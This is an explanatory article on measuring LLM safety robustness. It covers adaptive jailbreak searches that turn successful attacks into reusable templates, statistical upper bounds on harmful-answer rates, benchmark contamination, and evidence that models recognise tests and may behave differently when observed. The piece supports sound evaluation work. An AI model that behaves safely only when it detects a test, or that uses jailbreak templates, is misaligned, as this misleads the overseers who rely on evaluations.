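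When the search ends, the tester freezes the prompts, has a person confirm which attacks succeeded, and groups the successful attacks by technique. If this produces ten techniques, the tester keeps the best attack for each, written as a template that can take any request.

The best attack from a search needs to be measured on fresh requests because, as with prompt templates, its score in the search is partly luck. If 50 candidate attacks each work 30% of the time and the search tests each one on 20 requests, the best will appear to work about 53% of the time. For each condition it compares, *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) runs 18 separate searches (three attacker models, six runs each) that score attacks on 20 items, then measures the best attack from each search on another 60.

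In the standing example, trying ten techniques five times each on 60 requests takes 3,000 answers. Each unaltered request should also get 50 attempts, which takes another 3,000, so the measurement is as large as the original grid. At the earlier price for Claude Opus 5.5, the measurement costs about $82 and the search costs up to $136, plus the attacker model and the judge. Long conversations would cost more.

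The tester can then report three results:

- the success rate of each technique on a single attempt;
- the share of the 60 requests that got at least one harmful answer in 50 attempts, with the techniques and without them;
- the share of the 40 search requests that the adaptive attacker broke within 250 attempts.

The first two are suitable for comparing models or versions. The last shows what one persistent attacker achieved, and a better attacker could achieve more.

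A frozen set loses value as developers train their models to resist it. Retraining can also create new weaknesses and, as He and colleagues acknowledge, a single round of searching before retraining can't reveal them. Each new version of a model therefore needs a test on the old frozen set, to show whether it resists known techniques better, and a new search for other techniques that work against it.

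## What a good result establishes

If a new version of a model refuses every prompt in the frozen set, its true failure rate may still be above zero. How high it could be depends on how many independent tests the model has passed.

### From zero failures to an upper bound

If a model fails a fraction p of the time, the chance of no failures in n independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. The value of p that makes this chance 5% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

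Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the statistical rule of three, after 100 tries without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 1,200 tries without a failure, the upper bound is 0.25%.

A tester with 100 items in 12 variants has 1,200 answers, but can't claim 0.25%, because the rule needs independent tries. A model that refuses to explain how to get into a neighbour's house in one wording will probably refuse in the next, so the 12 answers partly repeat the same test. The within-item correlation ρ measures this overlap. At ρ = 0, the result for one wording is no help in predicting the others, and at ρ = 1, all wordings of an item give the same result. With m answers per item:

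Effective number of answers = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,200 answers count as 1,200 ÷ 6.5, or about 185, and the bound rises to 1.6%.

Kaur (2026) warns in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that using an effective number of tries in a formula for independent tries is only an approximation. A beta-binomial model, which gives each item its own failure rate, is more principled. For this grid, it gives a bound of about 1.0%, or about 0.6% with five repeats per cell, compared with 0.25% and 0.05% under the naive rule.

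A tester can't estimate the correlation from a clean result, because it takes some failures to see whether they cluster on the same items. The tester could use the correlation from an earlier version of the model, or from another model that did fail on the same grid. Another option is to count items instead of answers. None of the 100 items failed, so with 95% confidence, at most about 3% of similar requests would get at least one harmful answer when tried once in each of these 12 wordings. This claim is weaker, but it holds whatever the correlation between wordings.

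All these bounds also assume that the judge catches every harmful answer. If it misses half of them, the true rate could be twice as high.

### How far a clean result should shift the odds

Kaur compares two hypotheses: that a model gives harmful answers at some rate, and that it does so at half that rate. The strength of a clean result is the ratio between its probabilities under the two:

Likelihood ratio = ((1 − higher rate) ÷ (1 − lower rate))ⁿ

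The main example uses 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests. If the two possible failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result, with no failures, is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. Someone who started with even odds would then give the higher rate a 7% chance. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers that chance only from 50% to 44%, because a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of passing all 520.

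Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure, which is true at a failure rate of 1% but not at 0.1%. At 0.1%, one failure in 520 prompts shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5 towards the higher rate, while a clean result shifts them by 1.3 towards the lower. At 1%, the clean result carries about 1.4 times as much information as the single failure, but the comparison is a little odd because both results favour the lower rate. A model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five of 520 prompts, so one failure is fewer than expected.

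The table shows how many independent prompts a clean result needs to shift the odds by a given factor. The column headings give the higher of the two rates.

| Shift in the odds | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The right row depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who starts with even odds that a model is safe, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs evidence that raises those odds by a factor of 100.

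Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as the largest feasible test. On that assumption, no clean result can even double the odds for a harm that occurs less than about 1.4 times in 100,000 answers. For such harms, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks. The hard part of a test that size is writing 100,000 harmful requests that are truly different from one another, not paying for the answers, which would cost about $1,360 from Claude Opus 5.5 at the standing grid's price per answer.

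Even the encouraging result at 1% depends on the prompts being independent. If the 520 prompts came in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, they would count as about 153 independent prompts, and the factor of 14 would fall to about 2. By the same approximation, the 1,200 answers in the clean grid count as 185 independent answers and shift the odds by a factor of about 2.5 at a rate of 1% and 1.1 at 0.1%.

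Comparing two models takes even more prompts. If one fails 1% of the time and the other 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 520 prompts per model, the chance is 23%.

An adaptive search can provide much more evidence per trial, but each trial is a whole search, so an expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. Kaur imagines a search that succeeds 90% of the time if the model is unsafe and 10% of the time if it is safe. One failure of that search is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts at a rate of 0.1%. But a search that succeeds 90% of the time against safe and unsafe models alike provides no evidence when it fails. A tester can't distinguish these two searches by attack success rate alone, and also has to run the search on a model known to have the weakness and on one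 known to be acceptable. Kaur says that developers routinely build models of the first kind but almost never report how often their red team succeeds against them.

### Wordings that the grid leaves out

A bound covers only requests and wordings like those in the test. If one harmful request in ten arrives in a style that the grid omits, and the model complies with half of those, its overall compliance rate is at least 5%, even if it refuses every harmful request in the grid.

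Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. On a similarity scale where identical texts score 1, prompts within the benchmarks averaged 0.19 with each other and 0.055 with the real messages. By a different measure, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real messages, so a good score on both doesn't show that they cover the same real population.

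This gap counts against the benchmarks less than it seems to, because most real users aren't asking for anything harmful, so we would expect their messages to differ from a list of harmful requests. Kaur acknowledges that the comparison can't show how close the benchmarks are to real attacks, and knows of no large public collection of attack traffic to compare them with instead.

A tester with access to a product's logs can better estimate the failure rate users would experience by weighting each column by how common that style is. Suppose 70% of users write plainly, 25% make typos and 5% write in capitals, and the model's failure rates for these styles are 1%, 2% and 10%. The unweighted average is 4.3%, but users would experience a rate of 1.7%. The logs may also contain styles missing from the grid. The weights don't matter for a worst-case score, because an attacker can choose the rarest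 style.

### Wordings that the model has trained on

A model may also pass because the test was in its training data. If it has learned the published wordings of a capability grid, it will do worse on new ones. But a model that has learned the answers may give them however the questions are worded, and it will then have the same high average, small spread and high worst-case score as a robust model. Only testing it on new items can reveal this.

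A model that does well on a safety grid may have learned to refuse particular phrasings without learning to avoid the harm. Kaur therefore recommends reporting results on attack families the developer hasn't trained against, alongside results on known families.

To check whether a model has learned the test's wordings, a tester can publish eight of the 12 variants, keep four secret, and compare the average scores on the two sets. The averages will usually differ even without training on the test, because some wordings are harder than others. If the wordings' true scores have a standard deviation of 4.5 points, as in the earlier planning example, the gap between the averages will have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points (4.5 × √(1/8 + 1/4)), so a gap of less than about 5 points is weak evidence of training. A better check is to run both sets on a model released before the eight were published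 as well. If the gap is much larger for the new model, training on the published wordings is a likely explanation.

Public bodies have started to keep whole tests secret. In July 2026, NIST opened a programme that runs models on datasets their developers can't see, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. The programme starts with models that handle both images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Scale AI also built a 600-question chemistry test with NIST's AI centre and withheld the data. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale executive Max Fenkell says models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. Scale benefits from that view because it sells evaluations, but the reasoning is sound.

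Held-out prompts are harder to keep secret when testing closed models. A tester who sends them through a commercial API reveals them to the provider, and should check whether the provider's terms allow it to train on them.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can behave differently in a test even if it has never seen the questions, because it may notice that it is being tested. In EvalDetectBench, Li and colleagues measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They used 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which kind it was given.

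The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each family of closed models, the newest model scored highest. Google's rose from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These scores measure what models can recognise when asked directly. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, provided the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The transcripts of real use came from public sources, which probably differ from any provider's traffic.

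We can also look at what models write in their reasoning. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. These figures are lower limits on how often the model recognised a test, because it may have done so without mentioning it.

EvalDetectBench contains some indirect evidence that wording might affect whether a model recognises a test. In one experiment, all the models judged real coding sessions less test-like when Claude Opus 4.5 had written the answers, so they were reacting partly to style. Another transcript asked for a profit-and-loss spreadsheet and added that the final message would be graded. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the sentence about grading as decisive evidence of a test, while GPT-5.4 classified the task as practical work. This was a single transcript, and it was not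 compared with a version that lacked the sentence. A direct experiment would involve rewording the same request and asking the model whether each version looks like a test.

The measurement also depends on wording. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about transcripts from two tests of coding and office work. It classified at most 5% of them as tests when asked about the motivation behind them, but more than 89% when asked about their origin.

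Li and colleagues cite work by three groups, including Anthropic, who changed the internal signals that accompany a model's awareness of being tested and found that safety-relevant behaviour changed as a result. This is causal evidence that recognising a test can affect behaviour, but it doesn't show how large the effect is for a grid of reworded requests. A model that recognises a test might refuse more because it is being observed, or comply more because it treats the test as a simulation without real consequences.

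If a model recognises every variant as a test, all the results in the grid may be wrong by a similar amount, and neither the spread nor the repeated baseline will reveal the error. Kaur points out that adding prompts may not help either. If the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, 1,200 refusals may all have that same cause.

If the model recognises some variants as tests more easily than others, the resulting difference in behaviour can look like a wording effect. Heavy typos or a stiff template might seem artificial. The tester can take 50 transcripts from each of the 12 variants, add the EvalDetectBench questions and compare the share that the model labels as tests. With five questions per transcript, this takes 3,000 calls. A large gap between variants is a reason for caution, though it doesn't prove that recognition caused the difference in behaviour.

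### Wordings chosen after the scores are in

Selective reporting can also produce a good result. A developer who tries 12 wordings and reports only the best can gain several points, as Messing's estimates for Chatbot Arena also suggest.

Choosing which wordings to report after seeing the results can have a much larger effect on a clean safety result. Suppose each wording has a one-in-three chance of producing at least one harmful answer somewhere in the grid, independently of the others. If a tester fixes 12 wordings in advance, the chance that none of them produces a harmful answer is less than 1%. If the tester instead runs 20 wordings and publishes only 12 clean ones, the chance of finding at least 12 to publish is 81%.

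A tester can drop a wording that caused trouble without acting in bad faith, because there is often a plausible reason, such as the wording being ambiguous or slightly changing the request. Those may be good reasons, but the tester has to apply them equally to the wordings that went well.

The problem also affects research that uses language models to label data. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* cites a re-analysis of such research, in which changing the model or prompt led to wrong conclusions for 31% of the hypotheses. Someone who deliberately picked the configuration could have reversed the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects.

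The best protection is to decide before the run on the variants, the main summary and the rules for dropping a variant. The people who apply those rules shouldn't see the scores. If the variants have to stay secret, the tester can publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes if anybody edits the text. Readers can later confirm that the tester used the original list.

Developers still need to experiment, for example to find a system prompt that makes refusals more reliable. They can experiment on some of the variants and report the result on the rest, which they hold out. If they change the prompt again after seeing the held-out results, they need new held-out variants.

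Publishing the score of every variant tried, including the dropped ones, lets readers see how much the choice of variant mattered. In the example above, they would see the other eight wordings and their failures.

### What a report should state

A reader can judge a robustness figure only if the report states:

- the kind of user or attacker it describes, and whether it covers only these items and wordings or others like them;
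- the number of items, variants and repeats, with exact counts of failures and attempts in the same unit;
- who wrote and checked the variants, how many they tried, which they dropped and when they fixed the list;
- the exact model, host, system prompt and settings;
- the judge, the scoring criteria and the judge's errors in each variant;
- the result for every cell, and an interval that groups the answers by item;
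- for a safety test, the refusal rate on matching harmless requests;
- for a clean result, the upper bound and the correlation it assumes;
- which items and variants were already public, and how easily the model recognises them as a test.

Official guidance covers part of this list. NIST published a draft of AI 800-2, its guide to automated benchmarks, in January 2026. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft tells evaluators to document their settings, qualify their claims and consider publishing results for individual items as well as totals. The draft treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

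The draft is weaker on wording. Its statistical guidance counts two sources of variation, the choice of items and the randomness of answers. It does state that prompt format can also shift results and that an analysis may not account for this. An evaluator could apparently follow the draft without reporting how much wording affected the results.

The Princeton researchers want NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement and to recommend that reports show how results change with rewording. They have their own framework to promote, but they also have relevant evidence from 14 models. They found that AI agents often handled technical faults such as timeouts well, yet failed when someone rephrased an instruction.

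NIST's AI 800-3, which followed in February, addresses the first item on the list. NIST's *New Report* explains that AI 800-3 separates benchmark accuracy (performance on one fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Generalized accuracy needs wider confidence intervals, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A prompt grid needs the same distinction for wordings, since a claim about 12 particular wordings is much easier to support than one about rewording in general.

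There is less guidance for safety grids. The guide from the international network, NAAIMES (2026), covers neither how to interpret results nor red-team testing.

Developers' disclosures have often lacked basic counts. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about leading models, from 2023 to May 2025. Only one result included exact numbers of both failures and attempts, and no document described how far the answers depended on one another.

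Exact counts can still be ambiguous. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, a rate of 1.2% with a 95% interval of 0.3% to 3.1%. But the company had sampled five answers per prompt, or 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were harmful. Users receive individual answers, so the published count doesn't give the rate they would experience.

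Kaur's review ends before the 2026 system cards, such as Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5. That card reports 96.34% harmless responses through the API. To calculate a margin of error for this figure, a reader needs to know the number of responses and how they were grouped. The margin would be about 1.2 percentage points with 1,000 independent responses and about 0.4 with 10,000.
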